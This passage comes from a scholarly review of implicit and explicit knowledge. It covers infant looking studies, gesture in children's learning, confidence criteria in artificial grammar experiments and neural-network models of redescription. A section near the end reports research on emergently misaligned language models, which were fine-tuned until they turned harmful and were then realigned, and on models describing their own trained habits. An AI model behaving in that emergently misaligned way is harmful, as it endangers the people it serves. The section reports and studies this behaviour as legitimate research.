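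In the film, a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each of its two lower exits. According to Zimmer, participants first saw the mouse hide in one box and the bear come out of the tunnel on that side. In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. The bear either watched the mouse change boxes or was behind a door throughout and saw neither hiding place. The bear then entered the tunnel, and the researchers measured how long participants looked at each exit during a four-second period.

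As the researchers expected, the adults looked more at the exit near the mouse when the bear knew where the mouse was than when it did not. Of the time they spent looking at the two exits, they spent about 58% on that exit when the bear knew and about 38% when it did not. Strictly, an ignorant bear is equally likely to choose either exit, so the adults' preference for the empty side suggests that they expected ignorance to lead to a mistake, a simple rule the researchers had considered in advance.

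The toddlers showed nearly the reverse. They spent about 56% of the time looking at the exit near the mouse when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 66% when the bear did not. Yet they had reliably anticipated the bear's movements before the test, so they could look ahead. The difference between the conditions was clear for looking time but uncertain for first looks. Neither the toddlers' age nor how well they had anticipated earlier explained the difference.

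The researchers' most plausible explanation is that toddlers paid too little attention to the bear. While the mouse changed boxes, adults glanced back and forth between it and the bear, and did so more often when the bear was watching. Adults who switched more also anticipated more strongly when the bear knew. Toddlers mostly followed the mouse. A child who never checks whether the bear is watching cannot work out what it knows, whatever she understands about knowledge. But the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and it does not explain why toddlers looked at the mouse's side more when the bear was ignorant.

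Another of Zimmer's studies shows how hard looks can be to interpret. Children heard that one character "knows" an object is in one box and another "thinks" it is in the other. At both 27 and 36 months, they looked more at the box of the character who knew, although children do not distinguish the two verbs in their answers until they are four or five. But after the narrator asked where the object was, they showed a weaker preference for the other box. The looks show that the children registered some difference between the verbs, but a researcher who measured only the period after the question might have concluded that they trusted the less certain character.

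ManyBabies 2 weakens the claim that looks reveal an understanding of other minds in the second year of life. It does not overturn Clements and Perner's result, because its oldest children were eight months younger than the age at which children began to look correctly in the 1994 study, and none of them saw a false-belief story. Larger samples may not resolve the remaining uncertainty. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten years of ManyBabies projects in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* and concluded that infant methods have limitations that more participants cannot remove.

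The most secure evidence for levels of knowledge is that three-year-olds look to one place and confidently name another. In the same child, one piece of information guides the look and another guides the answer, and she can report only the second. This would be true even if the first were only a rule about where people go. The evidence for an early understanding of belief itself is much weaker.

### Hands and words

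Children's gestures can also differ from what they say. R. Breckinridge Church and Susan Goldin-Meadow studied this in 1986 using conservation, the understanding that an amount stays the same when only its shape or arrangement changes. In one common test, an experimenter pours water from a tall, thin glass into a short, wide dish, and young children say that the amount has changed. A child might explain that one container is tall and the other short, while using her hands to show how wide each one is. The difference in width, which makes up for the difference in height, appears only in her gestures.

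Church and Goldin-Meadow called it a mismatch when a child's gestures and words disagreed. They found that children who often produced mismatches gained more from teaching about conservation than children whose gestures and words agreed. Although all the children gave wrong answers, the mismatches helped identify which of them were ready to learn.

Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow found the same in 1988 with nine- and ten-year-olds solving equations such as 4 + 5 + 3 = __ + 3. A child might say that she added the three numbers on the left while pointing to all four. Both methods are wrong, so the gesture in a mismatch is not always correct. The benefit may come from having two ideas about a problem at once, which makes the child less attached to either. Pine and colleagues' study with balance beams also linked mismatches to greater gains.

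These studies leave open whether gesturing helps children learn or is only a sign that they are about to. Broaders and colleagues (2007) told some children to gesture while they explained their answers to equations they could not solve. These children often expressed correct methods they had not used before, but only in gesture. After a later lesson, they were more likely to succeed than children who had been told to keep their hands still.

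Broaders and colleagues concluded that the instruction brought out knowledge the children already had. If so, a child who does not gesture may still have the knowledge, like a patient with blindsight who has not been asked to guess. But the movement could also have created the idea. A child who has to move her hands may happen to group two numbers together and only then see that adding them would work. The other children could also have learned less because keeping their hands still takes some effort.

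### A level or a second channel

Church and Goldin-Meadow suggested that gesture makes new ideas easier to express because hands can show several dimensions at once, while words come one after another. On this view, gesture is a second channel for knowledge that the child could state if she had the words. Dienes and Perner regard gestures as something that accompanies thinking, mostly unconsciously. On their account, a child whose hands show width is thinking about the containers but does not yet recognise her thought as one about how things really are.

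In their terms, such a thought leaves factuality implicit. If it also links the width to a particular container, it belongs at E1 in their translation of Karmiloff-Smith's levels. The expectation behind a look towards box A would be one step lower, at level I, because it is not about any particular occasion. Gesture would then mark a stage between a routine and knowledge the child can state.

One way to test this is to check whether children can use the knowledge for anything besides gesturing. In 1998 Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow asked children to rate possible solutions to equations. The children gave higher ratings to solutions from methods they had shown only in gesture than to solutions from methods they had not expressed at all. This is good evidence against level I, where knowledge is available only to the routine that contains it. It does not distinguish E1 from a second channel,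 because a child who was aware of a method but could not describe it would also rate its solution highly.

Ruffman's counters could help decide between them. A child who is aware of the idea she gestures and lacks only the words for it should hedge when she bets on her spoken answer. If she bets all her counters on it, as children did in the false-belief task, the idea has probably not reached E2/3. Which of the two is right may also differ between tasks, since a child can easily show the width of a dish or point to a number, but has no equally simple gesture for another person's mistake.

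## Artificial grammars: correct judgements that feel like guesses

Adults can rate their confidence after every answer, which tests their knowledge of what they know more precisely than a child's bets do. Many researchers have collected these ratings in studies of artificial grammars, which are made-up rules for the order of letters in a string. After seeing examples that follow the rules, people can often tell which new strings also follow them, even when they say they are guessing.

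### Learning rules from examples

The psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the task in 1967. He used a finite-state grammar, which is like a map of one-way streets with a letter on each street. The letters along any route from the entrance to an exit form a grammatical string, and any other string is ungrammatical. Participants tried to memorise grammatical strings without knowing that there were any rules. Reber then told them that rules governed the order of the letters, but not what the rules were, and asked them to classify new strings. Dienes and Perner report that participants were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

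The rules are hard to spot. In one later experiment, XMXRTVTM followed one grammar, XMVRXRM followed another, and XMTVVXRM followed neither. People can do better than chance without learning the whole grammar. Several studies found that they mainly learn which pairs of letters occur and, to a lesser extent, which longer fragments do. A person could hold such a fact as a statement, "T can follow M", and consult it, or hold it only as a strong connection in a network, so that seeing M brings T to mind. In the second case, Dienes and Perner argue, nothing in the person represents it as a fact or as something she knows.

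Children can learn such rules too. Witt, Puspitawati and Vinter (2013), in *How Explicit and Implicit Test Instructions in an Implicit Learning Task*, showed 56 children aged five or eight a game of tug of war between teams of pandas with striped flags. A grammar determined the order of the colours. Half the children then coloured in flags for monkeys in any way they liked, while the others had to make a flag they were sure they had seen. Age made a difference only for the children who had to remember a flag. When the experimenter asked what they had noticed about the flags, no child in either group mentioned any regularity in the order of the colours.

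### Why failing to state the rules proves little

Adults also struggle to describe what they have learned, and Reber took this as a sign that their knowledge was unconscious. In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St John set out two conditions that such evidence must meet. Under their information criterion, the test of awareness must cover the knowledge that produced the correct answers. Someone who has learned pairs of letters may have nothing to say about "the rules", yet be fully aware of the pairs. Under their sensitivity criterion, the test must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. A faint memory of one pair can improve a person's score on dozens of strings, but she may not think it worth mentioning, or may have forgotten it by the time anyone asks.

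The panda study is open to both objections because its questions were general and came at the end. Confidence ratings are less open to them. Each rating is about a specific judgement the person has just made, so she has little time to forget. Dienes and Perner, in *Assumptions of a subjective measure of consciousness*, add that low confidence no longer causes knowledge to go unmeasured, because the experimenter records the confidence itself.

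### Knowing the rules and knowing the answer

However, a confidence rating measures only whether a person knows that her answer is right. She also has to know something about the grammar to reach that answer, and she may be aware of one piece of knowledge without the other. For example, English speakers are often certain that a sentence is grammatical but usually cannot say which rules make it so.

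Dienes and Scott (2005), in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, distinguish structural knowledge from judgement knowledge. Structural knowledge, or rule knowledge, is whatever the person has learned about the examples, including memories of particular strings. Judgement knowledge is the knowledge that a new string has the same structure as the examples. They count either kind as conscious if the person represents herself as knowing it, which is the explicit attitude in "I know that this is a cat".

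To find out about both, Dienes and Scott asked people after each judgement what it was based on. One option was knowledge from before the experiment, but hardly anyone chose it.

| Basis the person chooses | What it means | Rule knowledge | Judgement knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | She might as well have flipped a coin | Unconscious | Unconscious |
| Intuition | She has some confidence but no idea why | Unconscious | Conscious |
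| Memory | She remembers a string, or part of one | Conscious | Conscious |
| Rule | She used a rule she could state if asked | Conscious | Conscious |

The last two columns apply only if the person answers correctly more often than chance, because otherwise there may be no knowledge to classify. The method also raises the problem of sensitivity again, because a person who chooses "intuition" might have relied on a pair of letters that she was dimly aware of but could not put into words.

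### Two criteria applied to 200 judgements

Dienes, Altmann and colleagues (1995), in *Unconscious Knowledge of Artificial Grammars Is Applied Strategically*, used confidence ratings to define two criteria for when judgement knowledge is implicit in attitude. Knowledge meets the guessing criterion if people beat chance on the answers they call guesses. It meets the zero-correlation criterion if they are equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

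Suppose that one person classifies 200 strings, half of them grammatical, with these results:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called a guess | 52 | 28 | 80 | 65% |
| Confident | 84 | 36 | 120 | 70% |
| All answers | 136 | 64 | 200 | 68% |

Only the first row matters for the guessing criterion. Someone with no knowledge would get about 40 of the 80 guesses right, and would get 52 or more right only about once in 200 attempts. The person in the table therefore seems to have knowledge that she does not recognise as knowledge.

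The zero-correlation criterion uses the whole table. She was confident about 84 of her 136 right answers (62%) and 36 of her 64 wrong ones (56%). If her confidence were unrelated to her accuracy, a difference at least this large would still occur about half the time. So there is no good evidence that she can tell when she knows the answer, and this criterion also points to implicit knowledge. But the support for this conclusion is weak because there are so few judgements. Her confident answers were right 5 percentage points more often than her guesses, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 18 points in favour of her confident answers to 8 points in favour of her guesses.

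With more data, the two criteria could give different results. If she made 2,000 judgements with the same percentages, a gap of 5 points would arise by chance only about 1 time in 50. By the zero-correlation criterion she would have some explicit judgement knowledge, while her guesses would still be well above chance. Both conclusions can be true, because she may recognise her knowledge on some strings and not on others. Dienes and Scott found this pattern in 80 people. When participants gave the lowest confidence allowed, 50%, they were right 57% of the time, but their average confidence was also slightly higher for right answers (69%) than for wrong ones (66%).

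The zero-correlation criterion can also fail completely. Dienes and Perner imagine a person who has worked out a rule that fits every example she studied but accepts only half of the new grammatical strings, along with half of the ungrammatical ones. She applies it with total certainty and is right half the time, so her confidence is the same for right and wrong answers even though she is fully aware of her rule. The criterion therefore works only if people are generally surer of knowledge that is correct. Some evidence from artificial grammar learning supports this assumption, since people who see the same string more than once answer more consistently on strings they tend to get right.

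### What the ratings showed

In 1992, Chan was the first to compare confidence on right and wrong answers in this task. People who had only memorised the examples were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Among people who had searched for rules while studying, confidence was strongly related to accuracy. Both groups studied the same kind of strings, so the way they studied seems to have determined whether they could tell when they were right.

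Other results were less clear. In 1997, Manza and Reber used different strings and found that people who had only memorised them were more confident in their correct answers. Dienes and colleagues replicated Chan's result in 1995, but mainly with strings longer than three letters that people saw one at a time. The guessing criterion has given more consistent results. In several experiments, people scored well above chance on answers they called guesses, even where confidence and accuracy were related.

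Allwood, Granhag and Johansson found an exception. In their first experiment, people did better than chance when guessing, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In their second experiment, people had more practice, their confidence followed their accuracy closely, and their guesses were no better than chance. The researchers still thought people were learning in the same implicit way in both experiments.

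Dienes and Perner offer two explanations in *When knowledge is unconscious because of conscious knowledge and vice versa*. The judgement knowledge may have become conscious while the rule knowledge did not, as with a native language. Or people may have noticed, for example, that they answered some strings quickly and inferred that they must know those answers. On Dienes and Perner's account, knowledge that people only infer they have is not conscious, as with the flashed word "butter". Researchers can easily test the first explanation by asking people what they based each judgement on. The second would be a bigger problem for the account, if true, because a close match between confidence and accuracy would not show that knowledge is conscious. Researchers would also have to find out how people arrived at their ratings. The two experiments also used different grammars, so the difference in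 results may not be due to practice.

Dienes and Scott's first experiment gave little sign that guesses turn into intuitions with practice. The 25 participants classified 58 strings twice, and they said they were guessing about as often the second time as the first. They attributed 81% of their judgements to guessing or intuition, and these were right 65% of the time, compared with 76% for judgements they attributed to memory or rules. They were also more likely to make the same mistake twice when they cited memory or a rule. Reber had predicted this, since someone who consciously follows a wrong rule will keep getting the same strings wrong. However, only ten people gave enough answers of both kinds for the comparison.

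Knowledge that people do not recognise they have may even transfer better to new material. Scott and Dienes, in *Knowledge applied to new domains*, trained people on a grammar and then tested them with different symbols, or with sounds instead of sights. People were right 60% of the time when they said they had chosen at random, but did no better than chance when they said they had decided consciously.

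### Choosing a grammar while guessing

One of the 1995 experiments separated two levels in Dienes and Perner's hierarchy. Participants spent seven minutes studying strings from one grammar and seven more studying strings from another that used the same six letters. At the test, a third of the strings followed the first grammar, a third the second, and a third neither. Half the participants had to pick only strings from the first grammar, and half only strings from the second. They did as well as people usually do with a single grammar and showed no tendency to pick strings from the grammar they had to ignore. Yet they did better than chance even when they believed they were guessing.

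Dienes and Perner take this to mean that people represented which grammar each regularity belonged to. In their terms, predication was explicit although the attitude of knowing was not. But people could also have succeeded without representing a particular grammar, if they had stored each letter pair with the time at which they saw it. Thinking back to the first seven minutes might then have made only the first grammar's pairs feel familiar. Dienes and Perner point to a 1994 study by Axel Buchner, in which people's judgements of grammaticality were unrelated to how quickly they could identify the strings. This is evidence against familiarity as the basis for such judgements, but it would be stronger if Buchner had tested the choice between two grammars.

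People cannot always control such knowledge. In a related task, people press buttons in an order that follows hidden rules. Goschke, and later Destrebecqz and Cleeremans, asked them to break the pattern, but they still tended to follow it. In another experiment by Dienes, people classified a string faster if the strings on either side, which they were supposed to ignore, had the same grammatical status. People may therefore find it easier to choose what to look for than to keep the knowledge from having any effect.

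Another of the 1995 results bears on whether guesses rely on a separate kind of knowledge. Some participants had to call out random numbers while they classified strings. Their confident answers became less accurate than their guesses, which were as accurate as before. Calling out the numbers takes up attention and working memory that people need to remember a rule and apply it deliberately.

### What people mean by "guess"

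People may say "guess" when they have a slight hunch but are reluctant to claim that they know. Dienes and Scott told participants that a guess was no better than flipping a coin, yet participants' average confidence in the answers they called guesses was 56%. Dienes and Scott therefore also looked at only the guesses that participants rated at 50% confidence, and 57% of these were right. Across all guesses, confidence was unrelated to accuracy, which makes it less likely that participants were using "guess" to describe useful hunches.

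Signal detection theory shows how much it could matter if people use the word "guess" loosely. In this theory, each judgement depends on evidence that is stronger for some strings than for others. Suppose the person in the 200-judgement example knew exactly how strong her evidence was, but called the 40% of her answers with the weakest evidence guesses. On the theory's usual assumptions, she would get about 45 of her 80 guesses right (57%) and 91 of her 120 confident answers (76%). Her guesses would be better than chance even though none of her knowledge was hidden from her, because by "guess" she would mean only that she was less sure than usual.

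Her actual figures were 65% and 70%, so her confidence was less closely related to her accuracy than it could have been. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau developed a measure of this, called meta-d′, in 2012. It is the level of performance that would be expected to produce the observed confidence ratings if those ratings made full use of the person's evidence. Dividing it by her actual performance, on the same scale, gives a ratio that is 1 if her ratings use all the evidence her judgements use and 0 if they are unrelated to accuracy. Unlike a count of guesses, the ratio is meant not to depend on how readily she says she is sure.

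This treats awareness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. But a low ratio may mean either that the person lacks access to her knowledge or that she uses the rating scale carelessly. Researchers now measure the accuracy of confidence in its own right, as in *Sociolinguistic Context Constrains Bilingual Advantages in Metacognition* (2026), which includes an artificial grammar among its language tasks. The older criteria are also still used, and *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition* (2025) describes both in a study of how people learn the tones of words.

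### Selecting the guesses afterwards

The guessing criterion has a statistical problem even if everyone means the same thing by "guess". After collecting all the answers, the experimenter selects those that scored low on a measure of awareness. Every measure contains some error, so some of these low scores are accidents. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains that this leads to regression to the mean, in which cases that are extreme on one measure are, on average, less extreme on any other measure that is imperfectly correlated with it.

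Shanks simulated 200 people whose performance and awareness depended on the same underlying knowledge, plus separate random errors. The simulation included no unconscious knowledge. On average, the simulated people responded 101 milliseconds faster because of what they had learned. Those who scored zero or less on awareness still responded 64 milliseconds faster. Most of them were aware to some degree, but random error had lowered their awareness scores.

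He found the same thing in real data from a task in which 40 people searched for a letter among others. They found it faster in arrangements they had seen before. Afterwards they had to say in which quarter of the screen the letter belonged, and 14 of them scored no better than chance in the first half of this test. In the second half, nine of the 14 improved and only two got worse, and the average for all 14 rose by 8 percentage points. Evidently some of them had known something about where the letter belonged and had scored poorly in the first half by bad luck.

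The same error could produce the table of 200 judgements. Suppose the person consciously knew 72 of the answers and had no knowledge about the other 128, of which she got half right. She would have 72 + 64 = 136 right answers. If she carelessly called 24 of the known answers guesses, her 80 guesses would consist of those 24 and 56 real guesses, giving 24 + 28 = 52 right. Her confident answers would consist of the other 48 known answers and 72 real guesses, giving 48 + 36 = 84 right. These are the figures in the table, yet none of her knowledge is implicit. The figures would be the same if she had called those 24 answers guesses because she was unaware that she knew them.

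Shanks's remedy is to measure awareness twice, once to select cases and once to estimate how aware people were in them. Dienes replied in *When does selecting out conscious trials create regression to the mean?* that researchers can calculate how large the error could be, and that it is sometimes too small to matter. Where it does matter, they can use a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. They test whether the accuracy of guesses lies between 50% and the level that mislabelled answers could produce, rather than whether it is exactly 50%. This is a good answer if they have independent evidence of how often people mislabel their answers. In the example, mislabelling could account for the full 65%.

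Bayes factors also help with the zero-correlation criterion, because they can provide evidence that there is no relationship instead of just failing to find one. In *Avoiding pitfalls*, Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021) proposed using them to classify whole participants, so that a person counts as unaware only if there is positive evidence that she lacks the knowledge. Malejka, Vadillo and colleagues, a group that includes both Dienes, a defender of unconscious knowledge, and Shanks, a critic, recommend using the data of all participants to estimate how well people would perform with zero awareness, while allowing for error in both measures.

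The dispute continues. In *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes*, Lee, Berry and Shanks (2024) extended the criticism to studies that compare old and new items that people fail to tell apart. Someone who calls both an old word and a new word "new" may still have been slightly more aware of the old one.

Better statistics also do not help if researchers test against the wrong baseline. In *Perceptual Temporal Structure Supports Rhythm Learning and Enhances Theta Oscillations*, Weng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had people press a key whenever a dot disappeared. The dot's durations followed a repeating pattern of five. Participants then judged whether pairs of durations fitted the pattern and reported whether they had relied on a guess, intuition, memory or a rule. The researchers concluded that people's knowledge of the rhythm was mostly implicit.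 They used Bayesian tests but compared accuracy with exactly 50%, which does not allow for mislabelled answers.

In 2025, Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer called selecting cases afterwards a sampling fallacy and recommended looking for functional dissociations, in which direct and indirect measures respond differently to the same change in conditions. The random-number result from 1995 is similar, but it compares two kinds of answer rather than two kinds of test. If people's guesses had been above chance only because they included some mislabelled conscious knowledge, calling out numbers should have made the guesses less accurate too. In the example, losing all 72 known answers would lower accuracy from 70% to 50% for confident answers and from 65% to 50% for guesses. In the experiment, the guesses did not become less accurate, and they were then more accurate than the confident answers. Mislabelling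 cannot easily explain this, so the result is stronger evidence of implicit judgement knowledge than above-chance guesses alone.

Dienes and Scott's second experiment only partly supports the result. Their participants called out numbers while studying the strings, not while classifying them. Calling out numbers reduced the accuracy of answers based on memory or rules, but only among participants who had been searching for rules. It had no detectable effect on answers based on guessing or intuition.

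## Neural networks: can a system redescribe what it has learned?

A person's knowledge of an artificial grammar, such as "T can follow M", may be only a connection between two letters in her mind. Artificial neural networks learn everything by adjusting connections, so Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought the networks' knowledge stays implicit. Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, quotes their summary that what a network has learned is "knowledge in the system, but it is not yet knowledge to the system".

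### Weights and activations

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, a number that changes with every input. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights a little after each example. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change.

McClelland's network for the balance scale learned from examples to predict which side would go down. Early in training it responded only to which side was heavier, so an observer could describe its behaviour with the rule "the heavier side goes down". But no unit represented this rule. The behaviour came from the combined effect of many connection weights, which were the same for every problem. Units pass on activations, not connection weights, so no part of the network could take the rule as input.

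Clark and Karmiloff-Smith saw benefits in combining everything a system knows about a subject into one structure, but the system can then hardly use one aspect of that knowledge without the rest. Dennett warned against exaggerating this limitation. A trained pianist who has practised only with her hands will probably still learn an organ's pedals faster than someone who has never played.

A network can also represent information with its own activation and still use it for only one task. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, give the example of a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained in 1986 on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given "Maria" and "wife", it had to answer "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone's nationality. Yet some of the hidden units, which lie between input and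 output, came to respond to nationality. On Dienes and Perner's definition, nationality could count as explicit because it had its own state. But the network could use that state only to complete sentences about relatives, even if an observer could read it with a probe.

### A theory without a mechanism

The psychologist Adele Abrahamsen accepted much of this diagnosis, but pointed out in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had offered an insight and the inspiration for a model without a concrete design. Their most specific idea was to use skeletonization, a technique by Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky that removes the units that contribute least to a trained network's performance. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith proposed pruning a copy of the network so that the original would survive, as a child's old routine does.

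Abrahamsen doubted it would work. A simple network merges the steps of a procedure, and removing units would not obviously separate them again. Children also seem to copy much less than a whole network. When six-year-olds had to build a doll family that included a grandmother, many chose a child and a grey-haired woman, as if they had copied the meaning of "mother" and made her older.

Abrahamsen also sketched an account without any new records. A child who draws people by routine already has a concept of a leg. She might later gain a process that uses this concept to find the leg in her routine, which would let her leave the leg out. This is a concrete version of the objection that redescription may be a new use of old knowledge, and researchers can test it. A general process should help with drawing, language and counting at about the same time, whereas Karmiloff-Smith expected each to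 follow its own course. Abrahamsen thought the ages in Karmiloff-Smith's data were too similar for completely separate timetables, but not similar enough to settle the matter.

Dennett suggested that redescription depends on learning a language, whereas Clark and Karmiloff-Smith regarded language as a product of redescription. A small child may repeat "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" with little idea of what it means. She can still store the words, recall them and connect them with other things, so they give her a way to access knowledge that was previously only in her habits. Dennett offered this as speculation, but it becomes relevant again with language models, which learn words before researchers train them in any particular habit.

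### Adding units to a network

*Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription* (Brook, 1998) implements the theory in a working network. Cascade-correlation is a training method that starts with a small network and adds hidden units one at a time. Each new unit receives the activations of the earlier ones, whose incoming connections stay fixed. The units form a hierarchy in which later ones recode what earlier ones detect without overwriting them. This resembles Karmiloff-Smith's claim that old records survive.

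One model learned the French article task with the two dolls and their playrooms. Brook found signs of redescription in its errors and in how the role of its article representations changed during training. A second model learned to count short series and compare their sizes, and some of its learning carried over between the tasks. But another study, with artificial grammars, suggested that learning carried over only when the tasks looked alike on the surface. This is a serious limitation because a child who has redescribed a rule should be able to recognise it in unfamiliar material.

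The training method does the recoding here. It adds a unit when the network has stopped improving but still makes too many errors, whereas in Karmiloff-Smith's account success triggers the recoding.

### A second network that places bets

Cleeremans and colleagues kept the first network as it was and added a second one to monitor it. The first network identified digits shaped like those on a digital watch. It had seven input units to represent the shape, 100 hidden units, and ten outputs, one for each digit. Its hidden units fed into the second network, which had 100 hidden units of its own and two outputs, a high bet and a low bet. Cleeremans and colleagues trained the second network to bet high when the first identified the digit correctly and low when it did not.

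Early in training, the first network was usually wrong, and the second did well by nearly always betting low. Later, the first was usually right, and the second did well by mostly betting high. In between, around the 40th of 200 rounds, the first network was right about half the time, so neither habit could help. This was the hardest test of whether the second network could tell right answers from wrong ones, and its bets were no better than chance. It may have learned to tell them apart afterwards, but the percentage of good bets cannot show this, because it would also have risen if the second network had always bet high.

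In another simulation, the second network had to use the activations of a smaller digit network's five hidden units to reproduce the state of all 35 of that network's units. After 50 to 100 rounds, it did this better than the digit network identified digits. Cleeremans and colleagues concluded that knowledge becomes available for redescription once it is stable, even if performance is still poor. That would fit the experiments with blocks, where children seemed to need a settled method more than a successful one. However, the comparison favours the second network, because five of the 35 values it had to reproduce were its own inputs and ten more depended only on those five.

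In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) later separated betting from the task itself, using an artificial grammar. Their first network learned to reproduce strings of letters. A set of comparison units computed the difference between this network's input and output at each letter position, and a second network based its bets on these differences. They first trained the second network to bet on random patterns. They then reset the first network and trained it on the grammar, so the second network could not have memorised which strings deserved a high bet.

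Pasquali and colleagues compared the results with an experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, in which people bet on their own judgements before and after learning the rules. Nobody can tell a network like this a rule, so Pasquali and colleagues gave some networks longer training instead. The percentages below follow from their figures.

| | Right when betting high | Right when betting low |
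|---|---|---|
| People who did not know the rules | 85% | 77% |
| People who knew the rules | 88% | 51% |
| Networks with short training | 81% | 65% |
| Networks with long training | 99% | 96% |

Pasquali and colleagues counted a bet as good if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. With longer training, the networks' good bets rose from 56% to 65%, which they considered a good fit to the human data. The fit looks weaker in the table. Learning the rules made people much better at telling when they were right, but after longer training 98% of the networks' answers were right, which left almost no wrong answers to tell apart from right ones. Always betting high would have made 98% of their bets good. Longer training is therefore a poor substitute for learning a rule.

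The networks with short training were supposed to lack awareness, but their high bets were right noticeably more often than their low ones. By the zero-correlation criterion, this would indicate some explicit judgement knowledge.

The second network receives a record of error, not of the grammar. Nothing in that record represents "T can follow M", so at best the network resembles a person who trusts her judgement without knowing the rule behind it. Karmiloff-Smith's E1, however, requires access to the parts of the routine. Pasquali and colleagues also set a stricter standard than the earlier work had met. In a simulation of a card-gambling task, the second network read the first one's hidden units directly and learned alongside it. They concluded that this knowledge was in the system but not available to it, because the second network did not represent accuracy independently of the task.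 The betting network of 2007 had much the same design.

### Turning a winning strategy into a losing one

A network could operate on its own knowledge more easily if that knowledge were a pattern of activation from the start. Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, built a system that works this way. One part takes examples of a task, such as hands of cards with the bets and winnings that followed, and condenses them into a single pattern. Another part uses the pattern to set the connection weights of a task network, which then plays the game. Because the strategy is a pattern, the system can also use it as input. Given the pattern for winning at poker, it can compute a new pattern for losing at poker and use it to play.

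In each game, the player bet on a two-card hand. There were five games with eight variants each, making 40 tasks. The researchers trained the system on 36 of them and held back the four in which the aim was to lose at poker. The system learned the change from winning to losing on the other four games and then applied it to poker. On its first attempt, it earned 85% of what a perfect player would have.

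Lampinen and McClelland also taught 19 people a simple version of poker and then told them to lose. The participants earned 64% of the best possible amount both before and after the change. The system had been trained to lose at four similar games and the participants had not, so the comparison does not show that the system is more adaptable than people.

Another experiment is better evidence that the system succeeded because it transformed the pattern. The system moved around a room where it earned rewards for picking up objects of one colour and penalties for another. In training, red was always good and blue always bad. When the researchers reversed these roles, a version that transformed its pattern in response to the words "switch colors" earned 69% of the best possible reward. A version that received only a verbal description of the new task scored minus 93%, so it mostly went on collecting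 red objects.

The system can sometimes change one part of what it has learned and keep the rest. For example, after learning to recognise red triangles, it could switch to recognising cyan triangles without having seen any. With enough training on such switches, it could also make new ones. It kept the original pattern too. These abilities are close to those Karmiloff-Smith attributed to E1.

McClelland describes the pattern as a more explicit representation of what might be implicit in the connection weights. But Lampinen and McClelland's system needs the pattern to set up the routine, whereas Karmiloff-Smith's children learn the routine first and represent it explicitly later. No part of the system examines a routine it has already mastered to work out what the routine contains.

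*DREAM Architecture* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2020) adopted Karmiloff-Smith's term for a different kind of recoding, in robots. A learning robot needs a state space (the features it uses to describe its situation) and an action space (the moves it can choose from). Engineers normally design both. The DREAM robots run three processes at different speeds. The fastest carries out a known behaviour, a slower one learns new behaviours, and the slowest builds new state and action spaces. A robot that began with camera pixels and motor commands might come to describe a scene as objects it can push.

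This idea is broader than Karmiloff-Smith's, since the new description may help the robot with a task it has never managed. Recoding is part of the system's normal operation, but Doncieux and colleagues divided the process into modules with fixed inputs and outputs and gave the robot predefined representations to start with.

### Language models that describe a trained habit

Unlike any of these systems, language models can put what they have learned into words, because they learn from enormous amounts of text before researchers fine-tune them, or train them further on a narrower set of examples. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on examples in which it always chooses the riskier option, none of which mentions risk, and then ask it to describe itself.

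In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuned models can describe habits of this kind without being trained to do so. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small change to the model is enough to produce this ability. The change was a rank-1 adapter, which adds the simplest possible adjustment to a grid of connection weights. Adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations also reproduced the full effect on behaviour. Each kind of habit had its own pattern, so the training had not given the model a general ability to observe itself.

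If one pattern can produce both a model's risky choices and its description of itself as a risk-taker, the model may not have to redescribe anything. Fine-tuning could strengthen a pattern for risk-taking that the model had already learned from text about what risk-takers do and what others call them. The model's description of itself would then be true and have the right cause, but the link between the habit and the word would come from other people's writing.

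Fine-tuning on wrong answers to trivia questions can make a model harmful in many other ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to produce this effect and then reverse it. The models rated themselves as more harmful while misaligned than before or after. But the ratings may be further examples of the harmful behaviour rather than reports on it, because a model that tends to give alarming answers may also give one when asked about itself.

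Models describe their habits much less accurately when nobody has recently trained those habits. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models behaved in nine kinds of test and asked them to predict the results. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items. It was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" rather than themselves. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. More capable models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. These results strongly suggest that the models were relying on what they knew about AI systems in general, but do not rule out that a model can redescribe a habit it has just acquired.

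### Preferences that no text could suggest

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models on random preferences so that the models could not guess them from common sense. The models made choices for fictitious characters such as Gregor Samsa, who had to choose between washing machines that differed in five features, including noise and price. Random numbers determined how much he cared about each feature and whether he wanted more or less of it. The training examples contained only the correct choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighed each feature.

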